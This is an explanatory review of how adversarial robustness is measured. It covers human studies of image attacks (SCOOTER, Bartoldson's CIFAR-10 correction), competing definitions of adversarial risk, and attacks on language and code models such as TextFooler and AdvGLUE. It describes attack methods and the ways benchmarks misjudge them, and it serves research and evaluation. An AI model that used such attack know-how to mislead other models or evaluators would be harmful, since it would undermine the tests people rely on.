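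An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. Let $D$ be the average rating of the real pictures minus that of the modified ones. The researchers chose a margin of 0.2 points, so they start by assuming that $D$ lies outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2. The data then have to rule out both possibilities, that $D$ is below −0.2 and that it is above 0.2. With $\hat D$ as the measured difference and $SE$ as its standard error, the two tests use

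$$t_L=\frac{\hat D+0.2}{SE}\qquad\qquad t_U=\frac{\hat D-0.2}{SE}$$

In a large study, the groups count as equivalent at the 5% level if $t_L$ is above about 1.65 and $t_U$ is below about −1.65. Suppose the measured difference is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.06, the two values are 4.2 and −2.5, so both tests succeed. In a much smaller study with the same measured difference but a standard error of 0.2, the values are 1.25 and −0.75, so both tests fail.

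Some participants rate everything more harshly than others, and some photographs look odd to everyone. Each participant also sees a different random selection of photographs. The researchers therefore use a mixed-effects model, which accounts for variation between participants and between photographs, to estimate the difference before they run the two tests.

The margin of 0.2 comes from the first three experiments. For each one, the researchers drew 50 million random subsets of 50 participants and recorded the average rating of the real pictures. In the experiment with the widest spread, that average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or just under 0.2 on either side of the overall average. This spread measures how much a result depends on who takes part, whereas an equivalence margin should reflect how large a difference would matter to an attacker or an inspector. The subsets also varied less than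 fresh groups would, because each contained 50 of the same 61 or 74 people.

The 0.2-point margin is strict. Individual ratings typically varied by about 1.2 points, so a difference of 0.2 corresponds very roughly to a d′ of 0.16, far below a just noticeable difference.

### Six attacks and 346 participants

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv tries up to 1,000 random shifts in the hue and saturation of the whole picture. cAdv recolours parts of the picture with a network built to colour black-and-white photographs. NCF recolours each region, such as a wall or the sky, with colours taken from real photographs of similar regions.

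The other three use *diffusion models*, networks that generate pictures by removing noise step by step. DiffAttack edits the model's compressed code for a picture in a way meant to preserve the picture's layout. AdvPP generates pictures that are likely both to mislead the classifier and to resemble the original. ACA searches the codes of realistic pictures for one whose picture the classifier mislabels.

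All six attacks targeted the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. Of the attacked pictures, participants rated only those that had fooled the classifier. The table gives the share of 2,966 photographs on which each attack succeeded, the average ratings, and the gap between those ratings, calculated before rounding. The last column gives the share of attacked pictures that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that processes both text and images, rated as modified.

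| Attack | Success rate | Real pictures | Modified pictures | Gap | Caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89% |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90% |
| NCF | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29% |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61% |

No attack came within the margin of 0.2. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times as large. The researchers later ran a seventh study on a relative of the winning 2021 method and found a gap of 1.01, with a success rate of only 3.6%.

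The unaltered photographs came from the same collection in every experiment, but their average rating ranged from 0.59 to 1.03. People who had to look for AdvPP's subtle changes also became more suspicious of real photographs, and took about 23 minutes in total instead of 18 or 19. This means that an attack can narrow the gap between the ratings of real and modified pictures by making the real ones look less trustworthy, and that comparing only the ratings of modified pictures across experiments is risky.

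In the researchers' figures, the more successful attacks tended to be easier to spot. Ranking the six attacks by success rate and by gap gives a correlation of about 0.71. Six attacks are too few to be confident of this pattern, but they don't support the researchers' conclusion that success against the model doesn't correlate with how imperceptible an attack is.

### What can a failed equivalence test prove?

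All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and the researchers conclude from this that people rate real pictures higher by more than the margin. The size of the gaps establishes this, though a failed test alone would not, as the example with the small study shows. In the seventh study, the test for a difference above 0.2 gave a p-value of 0.99985. The reverse test, for whether the data can rule out a difference of 0.2 or less, gives a p-value of about 0.00015. The other six results are at least as clear.

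The stronger claim that people "can easily distinguish" attacked pictures from real ones fits NCF and cAdv much better than AdvPP. AdvPP's average rating lies between "unsure" and "probably modified". If its ratings varied about as much as ratings across all the experiments, the gap between its average and that of real pictures would correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.9. Someone shown a single picture would then judge correctly whether it had been attacked about two-thirds of the time.

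The third condition also concerns averages over groups of pictures. If three in ten AdvPP pictures looked exactly as real as the unaltered photographs, the other seven would need an average rating of only about −1 to produce the published result. An attacker who can choose the best pictures would care about those three. Conversely, an attack could pass the test if half its pictures looked unusually real and the other half looked obviously fake.

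For most attacks, the published studies collected too few ratings per picture to show how reliable people are as judges. The 61 participants in the NCF experiment gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 attacked pictures, fewer than two per picture. AdvPP had about ten per picture, because only 241 of its attempts had fooled the model.

That model's robustness may also have affected the gaps. An attack on a classifier that resists small changes has to make larger ones, and the same method might produce subtler pictures against an ordinary classifier. To check for this, the researchers tested the pictures on four ordinary models and found almost no correlation between a picture's rating and the number of models it fooled. But all the pictures were made to fool the robust model, so this test can't show what pictures the attacks would produce against an ordinary one.

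### Nobody asked what the pictures showed

Participants rated how real the images looked but did not label them. The study therefore didn't measure the first condition of its own definition, that people still give the image its original label. Some attacks counted as successes may have changed the image's correct label as well as the model's prediction.

ACA is the most worrying case. The researchers describe its results as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 99% of the original photographs correctly, but only 27% of the ACA versions. Three other models labelled 30% to 36% of the ACA versions correctly. ACA may be very good at finding weaknesses that all these models share, or many of its pictures may no longer show the original object. Asking people to name the objects would have helped distinguish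 between these explanations.

NCF's garish colours gave it the worst ratings of all, but people may still give its images their original labels, since a red lizard is usually still recognisable as a lizard. If they do, the model's 92% failure rate is a real fault, however fake the images look. The ratings refute the claim that these attacks are imperceptible, but they don't establish whether the attacks are valid tests of a model.

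### Can a program replace the raters?

A study with human raters costs about £215 per attack. Rating an attack's pictures with GPT-4o costs at most about $5, so the researchers gave the model nearly the same instructions and the same five-point scale. GPT-4o rated 96% of real photographs as real and detected about nine in ten pictures from four of the attacks. It detected only 29% of the AdvPP pictures, giving them an average rating of +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people.

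GPT-4o therefore worked well on changes that people found obvious and failed on the subtlest ones, where a tester most needs help. A tester could use it to reject conspicuous attacks with little effort, but not to certify that an attack is imperceptible. Other models would need to be compared with people separately. GPT-4o also answered only the question about realness, so a tester would learn nothing about labels even if its answers matched people's perfectly.

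The researchers also tested 15 automatic measures that compare a picture with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between each measure's scores and people's average ratings of the same pictures. TOPIQ did best overall, with correlations of 0.46 on SemAdv, 0.27 on DiffAttack and less than 0.15 on cAdv, NCF, AdvPP and ACA. No measure exceeded 0.17 on any of those last four attacks.

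Some of these correlations would be low even for a perfect measure. The average of one or two people's ratings is a noisy estimate of what people in general would say, and NCF's ratings were nearly all close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict. Neither reason explains the results well for AdvPP, which had about ten ratings per picture and a best correlation of 0.10.

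Measures that compare whole collections of images seemed to do even worse. A version of the Fréchet distance ranked NCF as the most realistic attack and AdvPP as the least, the opposite of people's ranking. Part of this reversal may be due to collection size, because the distance tends to be larger for small collections and NCF had more than ten times as many images as AdvPP.

### One blue goldfinch, three verdicts

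The judges in the 2018 contest would accept the goldfinch photograph with the feathers turned blue, because it clearly shows a bird. The annotators in the 2021 competition would see it beside the yellow original and have to decide whether the new colour changes the meaning. The participants in *SCOOTER* would probably rate it "definitely modified". All three answers can be right, because each group is asked a different question. To study label preservation, researchers have to ask people to label the image, with the same choices as the model and without showing them the original.

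The right viewing time depends on the situation the test represents. Participants in *SCOOTER* had no time limit and took about six to eight seconds per picture. The 2021 quality scale lowers a picture's score if people can't recognise it "at a glance". A picture that takes people ten seconds to decipher is a fair test for software that sorts a photo library, but a poor one for software that replaces a driver's quick look at the road.

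The share of judges who must agree can matter as much as the question they are asked. The table shows how often a picture would pass under each of two voting rules, depending on the share of people who would accept it and assuming that judges decide independently.

| Share of people who accept the picture | All of three judges | Majority of five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 51% | 94% |
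| 60% | 22% | 68% |

Accepting images by majority vote lets many doubtful ones into a test, while requiring unanimity excludes many that most people can recognize. Recording every judge's answer lets other researchers apply their own agreement threshold later.

Cost limits all of these choices. At *SCOOTER*'s rate of about 4p per rating, five ratings for each of 5,000 attacked pictures would cost around £1,100. Asking people to choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes would take longer and cost more. An attack that adapts to its target also produces different pictures for every model, so testing a single attack on a leaderboard of 50 models would cost about £54,000.

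Judging a random sample is much cheaper. Five people could judge 200 of one model's attacked pictures for about £43. If 10% of the sample were invalid, the true share would probably be between about 6% and 14%, which is precise enough to tell whether the model's score needs correcting.

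## What happens to a robustness score when the perturbation rule is wrong?

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images and the model keeps the original label on 740 of them, so the reported robust accuracy is 74%. People then check the other 260 and find that 100 are invalid because they no longer match their original labels. If the tester drops those 100, the score rises to 740/900, or about 82%.

The 82% is only an estimate, because an attack normally stops once it has fooled the model. A different image within the same budget might have fooled it while still showing the original content. If such an image exists for all 100 photographs, the 74% score is correct. If none exists for any of them, the model withstands every valid change to those photographs and should score 840/1,000, or 84%. To find out, the tester would have to repeat the attack and reject invalid images during the search.

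### Credit for keeping the wrong label

An unsound rule can also make a model look more robust than it is. If a change within the budget turns an image of a frog into one of a deer, a model that still answers "frog" gets a point. Suppose people also check one attacked version of each of the 740 images scored as correct, and reject 60 of those versions. The score on the remaining images is 680/840, or 81%.

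The reported score is too low if invalid images make up a larger share of the failures than of the successes, and too high if the reverse is true. In this example, they make up 38% of the failures. If they also made up 38% of the successes, dropping them all would leave the score at 74%.

Invalid successes are harder to find, because an ordinary attack searches only for images that change the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues had to build a separate attack to find invalid successes, and a tester who checks only AutoAttack's output will probably miss most of them.

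An incomplete perturbation rule, one that leaves out some content-preserving changes, hides a model's failures on those changes. For example, a leaderboard that allows only L-infinity changes would not show how badly Laidlaw and colleagues' L-infinity-trained model did under warping.

Adding more norms and larger budgets may expose some of these failures, but it can also produce more invalid images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, tests ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 under three norms, with L-infinity budgets of up to 0.3 (about 77/255). This is far above 27/255, where the rule must be unsound for at least one CIFAR-10 image. If a model fails at 0.3, someone needs to look at the image before calling the failure a hidden weakness.

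### Which answer should the model's answer match?

Researchers have tried to fix the scoring by changing the definition of an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups the definitions by what they compare the model's answer on the changed input with. Let $h$ be the model, $c$ the true labels, $x$ the original input and $x'$ a changed version within the budget.

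- *Prediction change* counts an error if $h(x')\neq h(x)$, so the tester needs no true labels.
- *Corrupted instance* counts an error if $h(x')\neq c(x)$. This is the usual benchmark formula, which reuses the original label.
- *Error region* counts an error if $h(x')\neq c(x')$, so the model has to match the true label of the changed picture.

*Adversarial risk* is the share of starting inputs for which at least one allowed change produces an error. In the error-region version, it is

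$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exists\, x' : \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\ h(x')\neq c(x')\big]$$

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, count only changes that preserve the true label, and subtract mistakes that the model was already making on the originals:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\\ c(x+\delta)=c(x)}}\mathbf{1}\{h(x+\delta)\neq c(x)\}-\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq c(x)\}\Big]$$

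For a handwritten 1, the budget might allow just three pictures: the original, a slightly noisy 1, and a version with an added bar that makes it a 7. The table shows whether each of four possible models has an error under each definition.

| Answers to the 1, the noisy 1 and the 7 | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Suggala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 (always right) | Error | Error | No error | No error |
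| 1, 1, 1 (never changes its answer) | No error | No error | Error | No error |
| 1, 7, 7 (misled by the noise) | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| 7, 7, 7 (wrong from the start) | No error | Error | Error | No error |

When an added bar turns a 1 into a 7, the usual benchmark formula penalises a perfect model and passes one that ignores the bar. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition largely because it gives a perfect model a perfect score. Suggala's version does too, but it doesn't penalise a model that still reads the 7 as a 1. It suits a tester who wants to know whether changes that keep the correct label mislead the model, while the error-region definition also covers label-changing perturbations that the model misses.

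Diochnos's group describes Suggala's definition as requiring an answer that differs from both the old and the new true label. This description is equivalent to Suggala's formula when there are only two classes, the case that Suggala and colleagues analyse, but not when there are ten digits. If a perturbation turns a 1 into a 7 and the model calls it a 4, the answer differs from both labels, but Suggala's formula excludes the picture because its true label has changed.

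All these differences disappear if the rule is sound and the model labels every original correctly. Otherwise, they can be large even in simple tasks. Suppose an alarm should sound when switches 1 and 2 are both on, but a model has learned that it should sound only when those two and 18 others are on. Changing the model's answer from a random setting takes ten flips on average. Reaching a setting where the model is wrong takes only about one, and in a quarter of cases the model is wrong already. The prediction-change definition therefore makes this poor model look about ten times as robust as the error-region definition does.

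The definition of adversarial risk also affects whether accuracy and robustness seem to conflict. If two nearby pictures have different true labels, an accurate model must give them different answers, and the usual formula counts it as fragile for doing so. Suggala's group proves, for two classes, that a model with the best possible ordinary accuracy can also have zero adversarial risk under their definition, as long as the true labels are those of the best possible classifier. For the older definition, they also need to assume that true labels essentially never change within the perturbation budget. The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it, and they still argue for adversarial training.

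*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reports that adversarial risk still has no universally agreed definition. Benchmarks probably keep the corrupted-instance version partly because it needs only one label per photograph, while the error-region and Suggala versions need the true label of every picture an attack might try.

### A CIFAR-10 score of 74%, or perhaps 79%

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much invalid images affect a benchmark score. They trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million mostly synthetic images, some of them repeated. It labelled 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 73.71%, about three points above the previous record.

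That left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images as failures. Three members of the research team labelled all of them, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They labelled the attacked images before the originals, so they couldn't use the originals as hints. GPT-4 also rated the attacked images. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's fell by at least 21%.

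The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 of the failures were valid and 727 were not. Dropping the 727 gives a score of

$$\frac{7371}{10000-727}=79.49\%$$

For 39% of the invalid images, most people gave the same wrong answer as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" and the others, which show nothing clearly, "ambiguous". If people see a dog in a picture that used to show a horse, "dog" is arguably the right answer. A tester who counted the model's answers on the roughly 284 deceptive images as correct and dropped only the ambiguous images would get a score of 80.1%.

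### How certain is the count of 727?

The raters judged every failure, so there is no sampling error from choosing a few images. The uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of raters, all from the team that trained the model, and from the rule for combining their answers.

The rule is lenient in some ways. One confident person can make an image valid even if the other two see something else. Lucky guesses also count, so if an image shows nothing recognisable and all four raters guess at random among ten classes, at least two will be right about 5% of the time. A stricter rule, such as the 70% agreement that Tramèr's group required, would probably reject more images.

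Other features of the study may have made the count too high. GPT-4 gave the original label to only 44% of the failures, and in a preliminary test a prompt that mentioned possible attacks raised its accuracy by about 5%. A better prompt might have moved some images into the valid group. The model also misclassified 632 unaltered test images, which count as failures under any attack. People may find some of these hard to label even without a perturbation.

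Small changes to the number of invalid images don't affect the score much. It would be 77.6% with 500 and 81.9% with 1,000. The choice of how to treat invalid images matters about as much. The score would stay at 73.71% if the attack could have found a valid way to fool the model for all 727, and would rise to 80.98% if it could have done so for none of them.

Nobody rated the 7,371 images that the model got right. The researchers assumed people would label them all correctly, so their correction could only raise the score. If people rejected 5% of these images, the corrected score would be 78.6% instead of 79.5%. The published correction seems about right for the images AutoAttack found, but it leaves out label-changing images that AutoAttack doesn't search for.

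### Is there a ceiling at 90%?

Bartoldson's group also estimated how far larger models and more data could raise the score. They trained many networks and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model does, using the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

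As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches 0.48. A straight line fitted to the trained models, $\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$, gives an accuracy of 89.8% at that loss. Training a model to reach human performance would take an estimated $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current high-end processors.

The paper compares this ceiling with an average human accuracy of 90.46%, which counts the 7,371 assumed successes and people's correct answers on the failures. The two figures are close, and the paper treats them as consistent evidence that invalid images make a perfect score impossible.

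The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers also fitted a second formula, which has a limiting loss of 0.52, and the same straight line converts that to 86.8%. Both figures come from extending the line well beyond the best trained model. Training also used softened labels, which give each wrong class a small probability. Even a perfect model has a loss of about 0.5 against such labels, so if the researchers also used them to measure the test loss, a limit near 0.5 might have nothing to do with invalid images.

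The human study is much better evidence that a perfect score is out of reach. A model that labels images exactly as people do has to "fail" on the deceptive ones. But the share of invalid images is less certain than the paper's often-repeated figure of 10% suggests. That figure is the participants' average error rate under the assumption about the successes. The paper's own rule classifies 727 images as invalid, or 7.3% of the test set.

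### Two photographs and a faulty budget

A smaller report also found that perturbations at 8/255 changed the labels people gave to images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes attacks on a defence that combines predictions from several image resolutions and network layers. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked CIFAR-100 photographs with a short list of possible classes. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model did.

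This was an informal demonstration with two hand-picked images, so it can't show how often such changes happen. A short list of classes also makes it easier for people to agree on a wrong answer. Still, the demonstration supports Bartoldson's finding that 8/255 isn't always a safe budget, contrary to what Addepalli and colleagues had assumed.

Fort wrote the note mainly to correct a programming error. Jie Zhang and colleagues had reported in 2024 that they could reduce the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round could move a pixel by 8/255 from wherever the previous round had left it. The program should have measured the distance from the original photograph. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could grow to 160/255. The first and senior authors both acknowledged the mistake.

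With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He helped invent the defence, and he tested a stronger version than the one Zhang's group had attacked, so the difference between their results doesn't isolate the effect of the error. But the case shows that a tester should measure the final distance from the original, even when every step of an attack seems to respect the budget.

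### Does ImageNet have the same problem?

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) studied larger photographs. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and fish, and used ResNet-50 networks to compute perturbations with a limited Euclidean length. People recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of the nine classes.

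People's answers hardly changed when an ordinary network guided the perturbations. With an adversarially trained network and a Euclidean budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. In another experiment, the researchers steered the pictures towards a chosen class, and people picked that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short viewing probably doesn't explain the effect.

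A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but it is much larger than the usual benchmark allows. These pictures have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a Euclidean length of

$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150528}\approx 6.1$$

Every change within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is at most about a fifth as long as the changes that disrupted 90% of answers. In the steering experiment, people chose the target class more than 10% of the time only when the budget reached about 9, and that was with the most effective network. Gaziv and colleagues show that adversarially trained models can guide an attack to pictures that people relabel, but they don't show that this happens often at 4/255.

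Perturbations could still change an image's correct label more often in the full ImageNet benchmark, which has 1,000 classes, than in their experiment. A change too small to turn a dog into a bird might turn one breed into another. Measuring this would require people who can tell the breeds apart. SCOOTER's ratings of ImageNet attacks don't measure it, because participants never named what the pictures showed. Bartoldson and colleagues say that the effect of invalid images on other benchmarks needs further study, so their six-point correction shouldn't be applied to an ImageNet score.

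### Can invalid images change the rankings?

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson's model as first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *VanillaBench* counted 98 models on that leaderboard in 2026, none published after 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack scores at 4/255 on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. The best of its four main models, Swin-L, scored 62.3%, and ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1%. Both are on the ImageNet leaderboard.

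Croce and colleagues' scoring method for RobustBench doesn't have people check the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues reported a score of this kind, 73.71%, and their own correction raised it to 79.49%.

Models probably differ in how many of their failures are invalid images, because each model faces different attacked images. If the number were the same for every model, dropping those images would raise all the scores but leave the order unchanged. Gaziv's results suggest that attacks on robust models change people's answers more often, so dropping the invalid images may raise the top models' scores the most. In that case, the usual scores understate how far ahead those models are.

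A model with a reported score of 71% would need about 1,070 invalid images, or 37% of its failures, to match Bartoldson's corrected score. That seems unlikely if weaker models tend to have fewer invalid images. Rankings are less reliable when the gap between scores is small. The two best earlier CIFAR-10 models scored 71.07% and 70.69%, a difference of 38 images. If the first had 700 invalid images and the second had 750, their corrected scores would be tied.

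Testers can't solve this by deleting a fixed list of images from the benchmark. Bartoldson's 727 images became invalid when AutoAttack perturbed them to fool one particular model. An attack on another model might leave many of them valid and make other images invalid. A fair ranking would need people to judge the perturbed images separately for each model, at least among models with similar scores.

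### Are models closer to people than their scores suggest?

Bartoldson's group argues that comparing networks with a perfect human score makes them look worse than they are, because people also give the "wrong" answer to invalid images. The average person's estimated score on all the images is 90.46%, so a network that scores 74% is about 17 points below human performance instead of 26.

Dropping the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%, but it doesn't reduce the gap between them, which is 17 points. The people's figures imply that they gave the original label to about 83% of the valid images the model misclassified, so most of the model's failures are real by human standards.

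This comparison is still unequal, because the attack searched for images that would fool the network, while the people only saw the results. Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer and run AutoAttack on them. The researchers point out that the human figures don't measure how well people would do if somebody attacked them directly. Likewise, GPT-4's figure of 85.31% doesn't show that it is more robust than the network.

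A model with a high robustness score can still separate classes differently from people. Reznik's group used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. Because these pictures weren't small changes to photographs, they test the boundaries between the models' classes more generally. Sixty people chose between the models' answers.

Each of the four models used to make the pictures matched people's answers about half the time on pictures involving that model. The average had to be 50%, because whenever two models give opposite answers, a person agrees with exactly one of them. The more informative test used 17 other robust models from RobustBench that weren't used in making the pictures. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures on which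 robust models disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

### What does a certificate still guarantee?

A certified model, like the MNIST one that Tramèr's group tested, provably keeps the original label on some test images under every change within the budget. The model's *certified accuracy* is the share of test images with this guarantee.

A certificate remains useful under Suggala's definition even if the budget is unsound. If the model gives every picture in the budget the original picture's correct label, it is right about every one that still shows the original content. The certified share is therefore a guaranteed minimum accuracy under label-preserving changes within the budget.

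Under the error-region definition, a certificate that the model's answer stays the same for every picture within the budget can prove that the model is wrong, because the model must then mislabel any picture whose true label has changed. The certificate guarantees correct answers only if the budget is too small for the true label to change, and a proof about the model alone can't establish how small that is.

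## Does the same problem affect tests of language and code models?

Changing one letter turns "The film is now worth seeing" into "The film is not worth seeing". A program that sorts reviews into positive and negative should change its answer, but a test that allows one-letter edits would count the new answer as an error. The test would also exclude "Don't miss this film", which expresses much the same view as the first sentence. Counting edits in text therefore has the same two faults as using pixel norms in images.

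A tester can make a change to an image so small that nobody sees it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable. There are small exceptions, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks just like a Latin one on screen, but a reader who compares two versions can see any new word or typo. Tests of language models therefore have to rely on preserved meaning.

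### Four conditions on a changed sentence

Morris and colleagues adapted Gilmer's rules to text and separated four conditions that earlier papers had often conflated. For each condition, the last column gives a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Condition | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
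| Grammaticality | No new grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | Heavy misspelling of several words |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unmodified | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

The conditions that matter depend on the attacker. People who download an illegal copy of a document may know that somebody altered it and not care, as long as the meaning survives. A change that preserves meaning can still change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

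They tested two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier then changed its answer from positive to negative, which seems right for the new wording, but this counted as a successful attack.

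The researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. They didn't ask how similar two passages were, because people may call passages similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

They then made TextFooler stricter by using human ratings to set higher minimum similarities for swapped words and whole sentences, and by adding an automatic grammar checker. The table shows the results on three collections of reviews.

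| Reviews | Meaning score, original | Meaning score, stricter | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences about films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. This may slightly overstate their robustness, because the stricter limits must also exclude some swaps that preserve both. The attack success rate for all meaning-preserving swaps probably lies between the values in the two columns.

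The loose conditions also affected a published ranking. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler also allowed less similar synonyms. When Morris's group tested both search methods under the same conditions, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose conditions and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

The stricter attack introduced no grammatical errors that the checker detected, but readers may still notice some. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people reported new errors in 40.6% of attacked texts, while the same checker detected errors in 17.7%.

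### Who rejected the 90%?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, put human checking into the benchmark itself. They applied 14 kinds of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, and filtered most of the results in three steps:

1. An attacked text had to fool all three of the models used to create such texts, and not only the one it was made for.
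2. Attacks on single words could change at most 15% of the words. For attacks that rewrote sentences, the researchers kept the versions that an automatic measure scored as closest to the original.
3. Five people labelled each remaining text. At least four had to agree, and their label had to be the original one.

The annotators first had to label at least 85% of a set of ordinary examples correctly. The finished benchmark, AdvGLUE, also includes some attacks that the researchers considered valid without this filtering.

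The paper's summary says that around 90% of attacked texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but its appendix doesn't support that. Averaged over the five tasks, the first step removed about 55 of every 100 texts from word-level attacks, and the second removed 26. People saw the remaining 19 or so and rejected 12 of them, or 63%. A text that fools only one model out of three can still mean what it did before, so most of the 90% were removed for reasons unrelated to validity.

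Even 63% is hard to interpret, because the same vote would reject some unaltered texts. One of the tasks, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qualified annotators labelled 80.4% of its unaltered examples correctly. If their mistakes were independent, at least four out of five would choose the right answer only 75% of the time.

The automatic steps also changed which texts people saw. The first step probably raised the share of invalid texts, because three good models should all change their answers when an edit changes the meaning. The second step probably lowered that share by removing heavily edited texts.

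On film reviews, people rejected 63% of the TextFooler texts they saw, but only 22% of those from an attack that adds misspellings. Readers notice a misspelling immediately but usually still understand the word.

At least one wrong label seems to have survived the filtering. An example in the paper pairs two questions, about learning mixed martial arts at 26 and at 24, labeled "not equivalent". The attack rewords the first question and changes 26 to 24. The model then answers "equivalent", which looks correct, but AdvGLUE scores it as an error.

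### In code, content has an exact meaning

A program's content is its behaviour. Two programs are equivalent if, for every possible input, they produce the same output or both run forever. This definition is precise, unlike the border between a handwritten 3 and an 8, but no program can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

Suppose a program could check whether any two programs are equivalent. For any program $M$ and input $w$, we could write two new programs. The first runs $M$ on $w$ and prints 1 if $M$ ever stops. The second prints 1 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when $M$ stops on $w$, so the equivalence checker could tell whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the equivalence checker cannot exist.

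Running both programs on many inputs can prove that they aren't equivalent if any output differs, but matching outputs don't prove that they are.

A tester can avoid the general problem by using only rewrites that are proven safe. The simplest is renaming a variable, for example from `total` to `t`. The two versions of the program hold the same values at every step, with one value under a different name, so they produce the same output. The proof holds only if every occurrence changes, the new name isn't already in use, and the program never looks up its own variables by name. For example, renaming `total` to `sum` would break a Python function that also calls the built-in `sum`.

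Renaming under these conditions is sound but very incomplete, since it excludes harmless rewrites such as replacing a loop with a formula. Because the proof covers every program, a tester can apply any number of proven rewrites in a row and still end with an equivalent program. By contrast, a series of tiny changes to an image can turn a 3 into a 5.

### Coding tasks also contain prose

A model that completes code has to work out what the programmer wants from names, comments and descriptions, so checking that a perturbation preserves behaviour is the wrong test when the program isn't finished. Renaming a finished function from `largest` to `smallest`, along with every call to it, leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but if the function is still empty, the new name means the model should write different code.

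In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) tested code completion on datasets including HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. In 62% of the inputs, the model received only a prose description, the import lines and the function's opening line. The other 38% also contained some of the code. The researchers altered code, descriptions and comments, one character, word or sentence at a time. They note that small changes to code, such as inconsistent renaming or different indentation, can break it, whereas errors in prose often leave the meaning intact.

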